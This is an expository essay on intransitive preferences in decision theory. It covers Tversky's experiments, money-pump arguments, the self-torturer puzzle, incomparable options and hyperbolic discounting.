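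Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight students had intransitive preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15% of the time.

The spacing of the gambles mattered, as the similarity explanation suggests. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, compared with 6 when Tversky widened the gaps between the chances of winning and 8 when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes.

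In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again screened 36 students, and this time kept 15. Their choices formed a loop in 30.7% of the sets of three applicants. The expected figure was 19.9% for transitive preferences with some random variation, and 30.2% for the rule of ignoring small differences in intellectual ability.

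None of the students in the second experiment had realised that their preferences were intransitive. A few emphatically denied it and asked to see the record. One, shown the evidence, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but when Tversky explained the rule, the student called it a reasonable way to choose. Tversky reports only this one student admitting a mistake, though Voorhoeve and Binmore describe that as the typical reaction. Most of the students said that people's preferences are and should be transitive.

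### Loops or changes of mind?

The students sometimes chose differently when they saw the same pair again, which makes the results harder to interpret. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates the problem with an adviser who meets her student Jim three times a week. She picks whichever of two places is closer to where she has been teaching, but her choices look like a loop: she chooses the alumni centre over the business library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time.

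| Day | Closest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

Jim's adviser has transitive preferences every day, and the cycle appears only when Jim adds up her choices over the week. Tversky's students may also have ranked the gambles differently at different times. His standard goes by what a person chooses more than half the time, so it would count the adviser as intransitive.

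Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used a different test. Whenever someone ranks A above B and B above C, a transitive ranking must also put A above C. If they rank A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, both must hold at least 80% of the time, so they must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, writing P(A,B) for the probability of choosing A over B,

P(A,C) ≥ P(A,B) + P(B,C) − 1.

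Tversky's student with the 15% figure also chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time. By this formula, the student should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time, or 6 times out of 20, but did so only 3 times. There were five other shortfalls of this kind, all small, and together they were not significant (p = 0.34). Only one of Tversky's eight students broke the rule significantly.

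Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles with updated prizes and two further sets. One student broke the rule significantly with Tversky's gambles and with another set of cash gambles, and nobody did with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. In the other studies of individuals they re-analysed, the clearest signs of intransitivity came from birds, 4 out of 12 of which broke the rule.

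Iverson and Falmagne had already questioned Tversky's own test in 1985. They calculated that, with the correct statistics, only one of the students he tested significantly violated even his own standard. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson instead found that Tversky's account explained the data better than the alternatives they considered. Regenwetter and colleagues object that those alternatives did not include a model in which people's rankings are transitive but change from time to time.

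However, passing the newer test does not show that a person's preferences are transitive. Someone who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but slips one time in three, would make each choice exactly as often as Jim's adviser does, so both would pass the test. Regenwetter and colleagues report that it correctly rejected 76.6% of 1,000 randomly chosen patterns that broke their rule, but a cycle with random slips like this one does not break it. Their results show that the evidence for intransitive preferences is weak, but are less convincing as evidence that nearly everyone's preferences are transitive. The test also depends on the assumption that people draw a ranking at random for each choice. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts this assumption with another way of analysing the data.

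*Risky decision making*, a 2016 paper, reports that several attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment did not find his pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* (2020), reviewed six replications and found many individuals who violated Tversky's standard in a predictable way. We would expect this if people ignore small differences, but people whose rankings change could produce the same figures. So it is still unclear how often anyone holds all the preferences in a loop at once.

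### Groups that go round in a circle

Jim's adviser is a little like three voters, one for each day. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described how majority votes can form a loop even when each voter's preferences are transitive. With four options, a group that follows such a loop can move from one option to another that every member likes less.

Suppose three committee members rank four plans.

| Member | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
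|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | x | y | b | a |
| David | a | x | y | b |
| Emma | b | a | x | y |

The committee starts with plan x. David and Emma vote to replace it with a. Clara and Emma then vote to replace a with b, and finally Clara and David vote to replace b with y. The committee has now moved from x to y, although all three members prefer x. Each member voted according to their own ranking and was on the winning side in two of the three votes.

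If the committee can still vote on x, it will return to it unanimously and may repeat the cycle. If it can't, because the members have cancelled a lease or demolished a building, they are stuck with y, like the self-torturer at setting 1,000. But each member, unlike the self-torturer, has a complete ranking, and the cycle exists only in the majority's choices.

Looking ahead would keep the committee from choosing y. Suppose the members know that votes on b and y will follow the vote on a, and that the plan left at the end is final. In the second vote, they know that choosing b would lead to y. David and Emma both prefer a to y, so they keep a, and it survives the last vote as well. Plan a is Clara's least favourite but David's favourite, so there is no other plan that all three prefer. The loop is still there, since a majority would rather have b than a.

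### Pollution without a conflict of interest

Chrisoula Andreou argues in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2006) that environmental damage can occur without a conflict between people. A single person, or a group that acts as one, may cause it just by following intransitive preferences that are well informed and easy to understand. Many other accounts treat the damage as a conflict in which each polluter gets the benefit of polluting while the harm falls mostly on others, much as each driver on the new link delayed everyone else.

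Andreou imagines a unified community that values both its health and luxuries whose production or use releases substances that cause cancer. One more day of these luxuries, or perhaps even one more month, brings great benefits and makes no significant difference to anyone's health. The community has the same reason to continue each month, but if it continues for long enough, its members will become seriously ill. Unlike the drivers, they already agree about everything, including whether to allow one more month, so an agreement to share the burden fairly would not settle when to stop.

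Climate change is commonly seen as a problem for governments because individual emissions are negligible. In the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), the philosopher Luke Elson argues that governments face the self-torturer's temptation too. A small rise in British aviation taxes might close a regional airport and cost people their jobs, while making a negligible difference to the climate. The same is true of many other policies, so a government that judges each one separately may reject them all. Elson adds that the choice is harder than the self-torturer's, because the benefits of emitting include food, energy and medicine as well as money.

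However, Elson's example is not a pure case of what Andreou describes. Britain would bear most of the cost of the tax while other countries would get most of the benefit, so it is partly in the drivers' position. Even a single world government, with no other countries to consider, might keep allowing one more month of emissions for the reason Andreou gives.

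## Whether acting on cyclic preferences is a mistake

Someone with cyclic preferences can follow them at every step and end up worse off than at the start, as the self-torturer does. Many philosophers and economists conclude that such preferences are irrational. Others reply that the loss doesn't prove this, or that some of the steps were not worth taking.

### The money pump

In 1955 Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes argued that intransitive preferences are irrational because a trader can use them to drain a person's money. Andreou illustrates the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with Alex, who prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A. Alex starts with C and $100. Because he prefers B to C, he trades C and a dollar for B. He then trades B and a dollar for A, and finally A and a dollar for C, which leaves him with his original computer and $97.

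To get from this story to the conclusion that Alex's preferences are irrational, the argument needs several premises:

1. Alex prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
2. Each preference is strong enough that he would pay a dollar to act on it.
3. He accepts an offer whenever he prefers what he would get to what he has.
4. It is irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free.
5. If preferences lead a person to act irrationally, the preferences themselves are irrational.

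The exact price does not matter. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so there should be some amount, perhaps tiny, that they would pay for it.

Whether Alex knows which offers are coming matters more. If he has no idea, his loss does little to show that acting on cyclic preferences is a mistake, because people with consistent preferences also lose money to traders who know more than they do. So the argument has to work even if Alex knows about all three offers from the start.

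In the story above, Alex can protect himself by backward induction, as Rabinowicz explains in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). This means working out what he would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there. At the third offer he would have A and $98, and would trade them for C and $97. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with C and $97, while refusing it means keeping B and $99, which he prefers, so he would refuse. Accepting the first offer then means ending up with B and $99, which he prefers to C and $100, so he makes that one trade and stops.

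Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight protects people with cyclic preferences, but in autumn 1997 he found a case in which it does not. The seller still makes three offers, but if Alex refuses one, the seller repeats it instead of leaving. What Alex ends up with then depends only on how many times he trades.

| Trades made | Computer | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | $100 |
| 1 | B | $99 |
| 2 | A | $98 |
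| 3 | C | $97 |

Alex prefers each row to the one above it, but he also prefers the first row to the last. He will accept the final offer whatever he holds, because trading moves him down one row and no offers follow. He knows this when he considers the second offer, so refusing it would mean one trade fewer, and he prefers one trade more. The same is true of the first offer. He therefore accepts all three and ends up with C and $97, as he predicted. Rabinowicz proved that this happens with a loop of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the small payments never reverse a preference.

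### What Alex must believe about himself

This reasoning assumes that Alex would keep trusting himself to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. According to backward induction, he should accept the first offer, so refusing it would be a mistake, and he might then doubt that he will choose well later. Rabinowicz thinks that a person who is sure of their own rationality could dismiss a few lapses as isolated mistakes. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), objects that this reply doesn't cover people who are less sure of themselves.

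Dougherty's own money pump needs no predictions. Jones owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, however much of each she already has. A seller offers her strawberry for vanilla and some money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Since she has all three flavours from the start, she can make any of these trades without the others. Whatever she does about the other two, the first gives her a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and some money, so she prefers to accept it. Similar reasoning applies to the second and third trades. If she accepts all three, she still has one pint of each flavour but less money.

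Dougherty acknowledges that the pump fails in two cases. The first is when someone's preferences form a loop over single pints but not over larger collections. The second is when one choice causes another. If accepting the first trade would make Jones accept the rest, and refusing it would make her refuse the rest, she should compare making all three trades with making none, and refuse the first.

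*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes another case in which foresight fails. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) aims to remove the doubtful assumption about trusting oneself after a mistake. In one of the pumps in Gustafsson's book, Alex needs to trust himself only while he has made no mistakes.

Suppose Alex again has computer C and $100. The seller first offers to go away for a dollar. If Alex refuses, the seller offers him A for C at no charge, and if he refuses that too, B for C at no charge. Alex would accept the last offer, because he prefers B to C. Refusing A would therefore get him B, and he prefers A to B, so he would accept A. Refusing to pay the dollar would then get him A with $100, and he prefers C with $99. So he pays the dollar and keeps C, though he could have kept both C and the full $100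 by refusing every offer.

To see why the weaker assumption is enough, suppose Alex could reach the last offer without having made a mistake. He would then have trusted himself to take B there, so turning down A was a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. So nobody can reach the last offer without making a mistake. The same argument, applied one offer earlier, shows that refusing to pay the dollar is also a mistake. Gustafsson repeats the scheme to raise the loss to more than $1,000,000.

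Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable for Alex, since Alex can't rely on himself to refuse the later offers. This doesn't undermine the argument, which is against Alex's preferences rather than his first choice, because the loop in those preferences is why he can't rely on himself.

Alex could also defend his choices by describing the results more finely. Perhaps he prefers C with $99 to A, but not "C with $99 when I could have had C with $100". Gustafsson replies that if people could redescribe results without limit, no behaviour would count as inconsistent. Two results should count as different only if a rational person may care about the difference.

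Some apparent loops disappear under this rule, though Alex's does not. A person might prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefer mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home to avoid a mountain would be cowardly. Staying at home out of cowardice and staying at home for other reasons are different results, so these preferences need not form a loop.

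### Does a sure loss prove irrationality?

Few people will ever meet a seller like Alex's. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, because whether a person is rational should not depend on luck. On his view, preferences that would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

Rabinowicz accepts that people with cyclic preferences are open to exploitation, but doubts that this makes the preferences irrational. An attitude can have good grounds and still cost its owner money. In a version of his example about beliefs, a woman called Ruth thinks there is a one in five chance that someone will brainwash her tonight and leave her only 50% confident of a certain claim. She has good reason to think that, if this happens, the claim will still be 75% likely to be true.

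A bookmaker sells Ruth two bets today. One costs $1 and pays $5 if the brainwashing happens. The other costs $15 and pays $20 if the brainwashing happens and the claim is true, with a refund if there is no brainwashing. If the brainwashing does happen, the bookmaker buys the second bet back tomorrow for $10. Every deal is fair by Ruth's beliefs at the time. If there is no brainwashing, she loses $1. If there is, she gains $4 on the first bet and loses $5 on the second, so she again loses $1. Ruth is right to distrust what she will believe tomorrow, but Rabinowicz shows that a persistent bookmaker who adds a small sweetener to each deal can still make her lose either way, even if she sees it coming.

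Rabinowicz recognises that Ruth expects her judgement to get worse, whereas Alex expects his preferences to stay the same. So he adds a second comparison, with a couple who share their belongings. Suppose the wife prefers a piano to a car and a car to a boat, while the husband prefers a boat to a piano. For a fee each time, a dealer lets the wife trade their car for a piano, then the husband trade the piano for a boat, then the wife trade the boat for a car. The couple lose money although neither has cyclic preferences and each chooses rationally.

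Rabinowicz thinks a person's choices at different times are much like the choices of different family members. In his view, being able to control one's later choices is useful, but rationality requires only that each choice fit the person's beliefs and preferences at that moment. This seems right about the couple, who lose money because they disagree. It seems less convincing about Alex, who has exactly the same preferences on Monday and Tuesday, so only the cycle in them explains his loss.

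Duncan MacIntosh defends cyclic preferences more directly in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010), arguing that it is not irrational to have intransitive preferences or to choose by them. Tenenbaum and Raffman explain the idea in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012). Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can still follow their preference in every choice between two options. They may end up with something they would gladly exchange for what they started with, but this follows from their preferences, so it is not clear why it should count as a mistake.

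This is a good reply for the three jobs, where every job is worse than another and a person has to take one. It is less convincing when one result is plainly bad. Gustafsson discusses a rule that lets people with cyclic preferences choose among many options at once. It excludes an option if the person prefers some other option both to it and to everything they like less than it. For Alex, the rule excludes C with $97, because he prefers C with $100 both to it and to A with $98, the only result he likes less. It excludes none of his other three results.

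It also excludes setting 1,000 for the self-torturer, who prefers 0 to that setting and to the slightly lower settings that he likes less than 1,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman make a similar point without a formal rule. If the self-torturer could choose once among all the settings, he would never choose the last one, even though his preferences between neighbouring settings lead him there. A person can therefore accept that cyclic preferences are sometimes reasonable and still think that Alex and the self-torturer make a mistake.

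Baumann (2022) argues in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that cyclic preferences can be rational. In one example, Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca for $6. He prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti, because each time the food is much nicer and the extra $2 hardly matters to him. But an extra $4 does matter, so he prefers pizza to saltimbocca. Baumann argues that Fred is not irrational, since he is considering both taste and price and cares disproportionately about larger price differences. If Fred cared only about taste, cyclic preferences would be irrational.

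Baumann gives figures for how much Fred gains or loses with each move.

| Move | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

After going full circle, Fred is back to the same pizza at the same price. His gains and losses in taste cancel out, as they should, but those in price add up to a gain of 0.797. By his own valuation he has come out ahead, though nothing has changed. Baumann clearly explains how a loop can arise from ordinary concerns, but a money pump exploits this same imaginary gain.

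### Is every turn of the dial worth taking?

So far we have assumed that the self-torturer does best to turn the dial each time. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) argue in *Self torture and group beneficence* that Quinn's reasoning is mistaken. Tenenbaum and Raffman report that the argument uses the kind of written record that Voorhoeve and Binmore later gave Alice, in which the descriptions of pain must differ in frequency between some neighbouring settings.

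At one setting, for example, the self-torturer might report slight pain 96.3% of the time and moderate pain 3.7% of the time, and at the next setting 96% and 4%. Even if she cannot feel the difference when she switches between them, these reports are evidence that the second is slightly worse. Suppose she would value being spared moderate rather than slight pain for the rest of her life at $4 million. The turn then has an expected cost of 0.3% of that, or $12,000, so she should refuse to make it for $10,000. Since no fortune would make up for the pain at the highest settings, Arntzenius and McCarthy conclude that at some point the extra money stops making up for the extra pain.

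Voorhoeve and Binmore, who find a contradiction in Quinn's description, also deny that the self-torturer should keep turning the dial under standard decision theory. Under that theory, her cyclic preferences are irrational, so she should reconsider them.

They suggest that Alice stop comparing neighbouring settings, because she tends to ignore the small differences in pain between them. Instead, she should compare each setting with a distant one, such as 0, and ask what sum of money at 0 would be exactly as good for her as moving to that setting. She should also consider the settings in an order that separates similar ones.

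At setting 11, for instance, she would have $110,000 and feel slight discomfort 19% of the time. Suppose she would need $60,000 to be just as happy staying at 0. At setting 749 she would have $7.49 million and be in great or very great pain all the time, and she would pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0. Setting 11 is then worth $60,000 to her and setting 749 −$50,000, so 11 is better. The best setting is the one with the highest value.

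Alice could not use 0 to judge the settings close to it, since she might ignore small differences there too. For those she needs another baseline, such as 1,000, which also lets her check the results from the first. If she would need an extra $2 million at 1,000 to be as well off as she would be by moving to 11, but only an extra $500,000 to be as well off as by moving to 749, then 11 again ranks above 749. She can also compare 11 and 749 directly. If the answers conflict, she should revise the ones she trusts less and repeat until they all agree.

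The method gives every setting a number, so the resulting order is transitive whatever Alice's preferences are. Its transitivity is therefore no evidence that her earlier preferences were mistaken. Agreement between different baselines would be better evidence, but Voorhoeve and Binmore do not show that people would usually reach it. Alice may also be unable to name a sum that matches a setting where pain and money are hard to compare.

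According to Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Quinn asked how the self-torturer should act given the preferences he actually has. Telling him to acquire better preferences does not answer that question, especially if he cannot change the ones he has. But if Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, a self-torturer who cares about expected pain and can see the record should not prefer every turn in the first place.

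### Cases without a turning point

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the record settles the matter. The self-torturer may care only about how she feels now, and she may feel no difference between two settings now even if she would describe them differently at other times. They argue that even if she does care about the record, a similar puzzle arises in cases with no hidden turning point.

Suppose each cigarette carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of a mutation that leads to lung cancer, however many a person has smoked before. A hundred cigarettes then carry a total risk of about 0.1%, and 200,000, or twenty a day for 27 years, carry a risk of about 86%. Many smokers would accept the first risk for the pleasure but not the second. Yet each new cigarette offers the same pleasure at the same small risk, so no cigarette stands out as the one to refuse.

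Standard theory leaves this smoker only two options. If each cigarette brings a pleasure u and a risk p of a loss L, then n cigarettes have an expected value of

nu − L[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

Each cigarette adds slightly less to the total risk than the one before, because the earlier ones may already have done the damage. So if any cigarette is worth smoking, the next one is too, and the best number is either zero or as many as possible. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this hard to accept, because someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits to avoid putting their life in too much danger seems perfectly rational. So does someone who drives slightly too fast to get to one meeting but would not want to do so every day.

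The formula assumes that every cigarette gives the same pleasure. If later ones gave less, the smoker could use the theory to work out when to stop. But quitting early seems reasonable even if the pleasure stays the same, and the theory does not explain why.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also consider a case like Carlson's, in which the self-torturer can slightly feel each increase in pain and receives $100,000 for each turn. It still seems rational to accept each offer and also to prefer poverty to lasting agony. Arntzenius and McCarthy reply that money matters less the more of it a person has, so at some point even a slight increase in pain will outweigh another $100,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that she might already be in so much pain by then that she would give all the money back. The payments could also rise, so that each one still matters to her.

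This answer does not work against someone who already accepts standard theory. If the value of each setting to her is a number, a setting can be worth less than setting 0 only if some turn on the way there lowered the value, so she must reach a turn worth refusing before she would give the money back. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a person whose judgements cannot be represented by such numbers, and the dispute is about whether that person can be rational.

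### One injection and many

In another of Tenenbaum and Raffman's examples, Barry has the self-torturer's preferences but no device. His chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at a setting where the self-torturer should already have stopped. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take one injection of a drug that will make his back worse by less than he can notice. Many injections would leave him in agony, but he knows the researchers want to give him only one. It seems permissible for him to accept, and perhaps he should.

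The comparison would be closer if Barry were as rich as the self-torturer, since $100,000 means more to a poor man than to a rich one. But even a rich Barry seems free to take a large sum for a change he cannot feel.

Tenenbaum and Raffman draw a principle they call Non-Segmentation from cases like this. A rational self-torturer who faces the whole series must stop before the last setting, but in any isolated choice she must, or at least may, turn the dial.

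Standard theory cannot satisfy both parts. If each setting has a value, and setting 1,000 is worth less than setting 0, then the value must fall between some pair of neighbouring settings. Under the theory, the self-torturer should refuse that turn. She should also refuse it when it is the only choice she faces, because the outcomes are the same. The theory permits her to accept every isolated offer only if the values never fall, and then she has no reason to stop before 1,000.

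Voorhoeve and Binmore could question the second part of the principle. We may think Barry should accept only because we, like Alice, ignore small differences. However, Barry will get only one injection, so ignored differences can't add up, and he loses nothing later by treating the injection's effect as negligible.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who at each stage has forgotten his earlier choices. He believes, with good reason, that his pain comes from an accident, and he does not expect any further offers. He accepts $100,000 each time and ends up in agony. He seems unlucky but rational, whereas a self-torturer who knew about the series and did the same would seem irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman think any theory of rational choice should explain this difference, since the two face the same settings and payments. Their own explanation is based on goals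 that have no sharp point of completion.

### "Go up once and then stop"

The self-torturer turns the dial because he would rather stop at the next setting than at the present one. But if he is likely to keep turning it, he may not have the option of going up once and then stopping. Portmore shows that much depends on whether he has that option.

On one view, the self-torturer should compare the results he could bring about. From setting 0 he could go up to 1 and stop there, which he prefers to staying at 0, so he should go up. The same reasoning applies at every later setting, so if he always does what he should, he will end up at 1,000. On another view, he should compare what would actually happen after each choice. If going up to 1 would lead him all the way to 1,000, he should stay at 0.

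Portmore rejects both. Against the second, he imagines a man called Imprudus, who would go all the way to 1,000 if he left 0, but only because he would fail to resolve to stop at 50. He could make that resolution, and would keep it if he did. Portmore thinks Imprudus should go up to 50 and stop there, and that his expected failure to make the resolution does not excuse him.

Portmore argues against the first view using the case of Quintin, who has reached 50 after resolving to go no further. Portmore grants that Quintin can go up to 51 and then stop, and that he would prefer to. But Quintin could do this only by knocking the dial by accident, which he can't choose to do, or by giving up his resolution for the extra money, which is the temptation he made it to resist. Portmore argues that giving it up would be a wrong response to Quintin's reasons, and that nobody ought to do something that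 they can do only by responding wrongly to their reasons. So Quintin should stay at 50, although he would rather be at 51.

This explains how a step can satisfy a person's preferences and still not be what they ought to do. But Portmore concedes that if a pill would cause Quintin to move to 51 and stay there, he should take it. That brings the puzzle back, because at 51 Quintin would have the same reason to take a pill that moved him to 52. Someone who offered him a new pill every week could lead him to 1,000 as surely as the dial did.

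### Judging a step apart from its series

For Quintin, whether to turn the dial depends on what he resolved earlier. Gustafsson instead assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach. On this view, an option that Alex passed up earlier should not affect what he does now.

This assumption conflicts with Non-Segmentation if Barry should accept the injection. Suppose the self-torturer will receive offers for exactly 1,000 weeks. In the last week, only one offer remains. Looking only at what lies ahead, she faces the same kind of choice as Barry, so if he should accept, so should she. The week before, she can foresee this. Turning the dial then means one more turn in total, just as accepting an offer from the persistent seller meant one more trade for Alex. So she should accept in that week too, and by the same reasoning in every week back to the first,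 which leaves the dial at 1,000.

Arntzenius and McCarthy, like Voorhoeve and Binmore, avoid this result by denying that every turn is worth taking on its own. Their answer implies that accepting some isolated offers like Barry's is irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman keep the judgement about Barry and hold that a turn may be right on its own but wrong as part of a series. MacIntosh's defence of cyclic preferences suggests a third answer, which is to accept the result and deny that she has made a mistake.

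Gustafsson argues against letting the series matter in this way. If a person's beliefs, preferences and individual choices are all rational, they don't go wrong at any moment. A rule under which only the series was irrational could not guide them, because people choose at particular times. If the rule required them to refuse the last step, then taking that step would be irrational after all.

The amnesiac is a difficulty for this view. He has the same preferences as the ordinary self-torturer and takes the same steps, yet only the self-torturer seems irrational. Gustafsson can say that both have irrational preferences and that the amnesiac merely lacks the information to notice. But then the amnesiac is irrational to have the preferences that lead him to take $100,000 for a pain he cannot feel, even when he has good reason to think he will never get such an offer again.

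## Incomparable options and preferences that change over time

Alex and the self-torturer lose out because their preferences form a loop. Even without a loop, a person can lose out in a similar way if they cannot rank some of their options or if their ranking changes over time.

### Options that a person cannot rank

In an example from Andreou's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kay can take a six-day beach holiday with her children or a two-month course in oil painting. She does not think either is better. If they were equally good for her, a slightly better holiday would beat the course. Kay would rather have seven days at the beach than six, yet she does not think seven days are better than the course either. So the six-day holiday and the course are not equally good for her.

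Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The usual sign is that slightly improving one does not make it better than the other. Andreou calls such options incommensurable, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) uses that word for values, such as liberty and equality, that have no common measure. Ruth Chang has argued that options like Kay's may still be comparable in a looser way, as "on a par", but this does not affect what follows.

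If all three options are open at once, Kay has no difficulty. She rules out the six-day holiday, because seven days are better, and takes either of the others. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) concludes that arguments of this kind need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice. The difficulty arises when the options come one after another.

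### Abraham at the mountain

The philosopher John Broome gives an example in *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001). God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Broome assumes that submitting to God and saving Isaac are incomparable. Abraham sets out but turns back at the foot of the mountain. Isaac lives, but the journey has badly damaged the trust between father and son, so Abraham is definitely worse off than if he had never left home.

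Staying at home is like Kay's seven-day holiday, turning back is like the six-day holiday, and the sacrifice is like the painting course. Setting out seemed reasonable because it could lead to the sacrifice, which is not worse than staying at home. Turning back seemed reasonable because it is not worse than the sacrifice. Abraham can defend each choice, but together they leave him worse off than if he had stayed at home.

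This could not happen if Abraham scored each outcome and always aimed for the highest score. If the sacrifice scored at least as high as staying at home, it would score higher than turning back, so he would go through with it. If it scored lower than staying at home, both ways of ending the journey would be worse than not leaving, so he would not set out. When options are incomparable, A can be not worse than B, and B not worse than C, while A is still worse than C.

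Looking ahead does not give Abraham a clear answer either. Alex could work back from the last offer because his preferences determined what he would do there, but Abraham's preferences do not determine what he will do at the mountain. They allow the loss but do not lead him to it, as cyclic preferences would. If Broome is right that people cannot create a reason for an act just by deciding to do it, Abraham's earlier decision to obey gives him no further reason to obey at the mountain.

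Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the first step in such cases is a mistake. Once Abraham is at the mountain, he can no longer choose to stay at home, and he has no preference between his remaining options. If he turns back, he should regret setting out. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person later does, so setting out is irrational even if Abraham goes on to make the sacrifice. Setting out could lead to something worse than staying at home, but not to anything better.

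Oddly, this means that Abraham could rationally choose the sacrifice if he had to make a final choice at home. But because he could turn back on the way, he must not set out, even if he is certain that he would keep going. A rule against choosing anything worse than an option one has already refused would let him set out but forbid him to turn back. Gustafsson objects that the refused option is a sunk cost.

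Caution does not always prevent a loss. Suppose Kay has booked the seven-day holiday, and a travel agent offers to exchange it for a six-day holiday, then a five-day one, then the painting course, and finally a slightly shorter course. The first exchange she accepts is final, and she finds every holiday incomparable with either course. If she refuses the full course, she might end up with the shorter one and cannot get anything she prefers to the full one, so if she is cautious, she accepts the full course. When the agent offers five days, she is therefore choosing between five days and the full course, and might take either. So if she refuses the six-day holiday, she might end up with five days and cannot get anything she prefers to six. She therefore accepts six days, although she could have kept seven by refusing every offer.

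Gustafsson concludes from a series like this that having any gaps in one's preferences is irrational. But Kay's preferences seem ordinary, and it is at least as natural to doubt the cautious reasoning that left her with one less day at the beach.

### Are the options only hard to compare?

Perhaps Kay's options have a ranking and she cannot work it out. Someone who can't tell which of two distant hills is higher will be no surer after a walker adds a stone to one of them, even though both hills have definite heights. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, argue that for any comparative expression, which would include "better than", if two things have a place on its scale, one of them is at least as high on it as the other.

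If they are right, Abraham made a mistake either in setting out or in turning back. Either the sacrifice was at least as good as staying at home, and he should have gone through with it, or it was worse, and he should not have set out. He may never know which, but he can know that doing both is wrong under every possible ranking.

However, Andreou points out that Abraham can make the same two choices if the options merely seem incomparable to a reasonable person. Even if two very different options can be measured on one scale, doing so may be too demanding, so people often treat them as incomparable. If the objection is right, Abraham's loss has a different explanation but remains almost as likely.

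Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that the argument about Kay assumes that if two options are equally good, anything better than one is better than the other. Someone could instead assume that Kay can compare every pair of options. She prefers neither holiday to the course, nor the course to either holiday, so she would then have to be indifferent between the course and each holiday, even though she prefers seven days to six. Her preferences would be complete but not fully transitive. Raleigh concludes that the argument supports incomparability only for someone who already has a reason to give up completeness rather than transitivity. Abraham can lose whether his options are incomparable or he is indifferent between them, because indifference would also permit both of his steps.

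### Rewards that look better up close

A person can also rank every option without gaps or loops, but rank them differently on different days. People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. In hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward falls quickly over the first days of delay and more slowly after that. A simple formula is

value = A/(1 + D),

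where A is the size of the reward and D is the number of days until it arrives. Suppose someone can have 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 13.

| Day | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 9 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 25 |

On day 0 the person prefers to wait for the 100. On day 8, two days before the smaller reward is due, the values are equal, and after that the person prefers the 50, although they have learned nothing new and the rewards have not changed. The extra three days' wait makes little difference on day 0, when it means dividing by 14 rather than 11, but a large difference on day 10, when it means dividing by 4 rather than 1.

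Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that people who keep re-evaluating their plans will stick to them in general only if they discount all future dates at one constant rate, which is called exponential discounting. A person who discounts this way may be very impatient but does not change their mind. For example, if each day's delay takes 10% off the value of any reward, the 100 is worth about 1.46 times as much as the 50 on every day up to day 10. If each day's delay takes off 30%, the person prefers the 50 throughout.

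### Do people's preferences really reverse?

In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) offered people choices between a smaller reward and a larger, later one, and varied the delays to both. Thirty-four of the 36 people switched from the larger reward to the smaller one as both delays became shorter. The psychologist George Ainslie reports that scores of experiments have found this pattern, including some with animals. People showed it when the reward was relief from a loud noise, or money after weeks, months or years, but not when they received small amounts of money during a single session.

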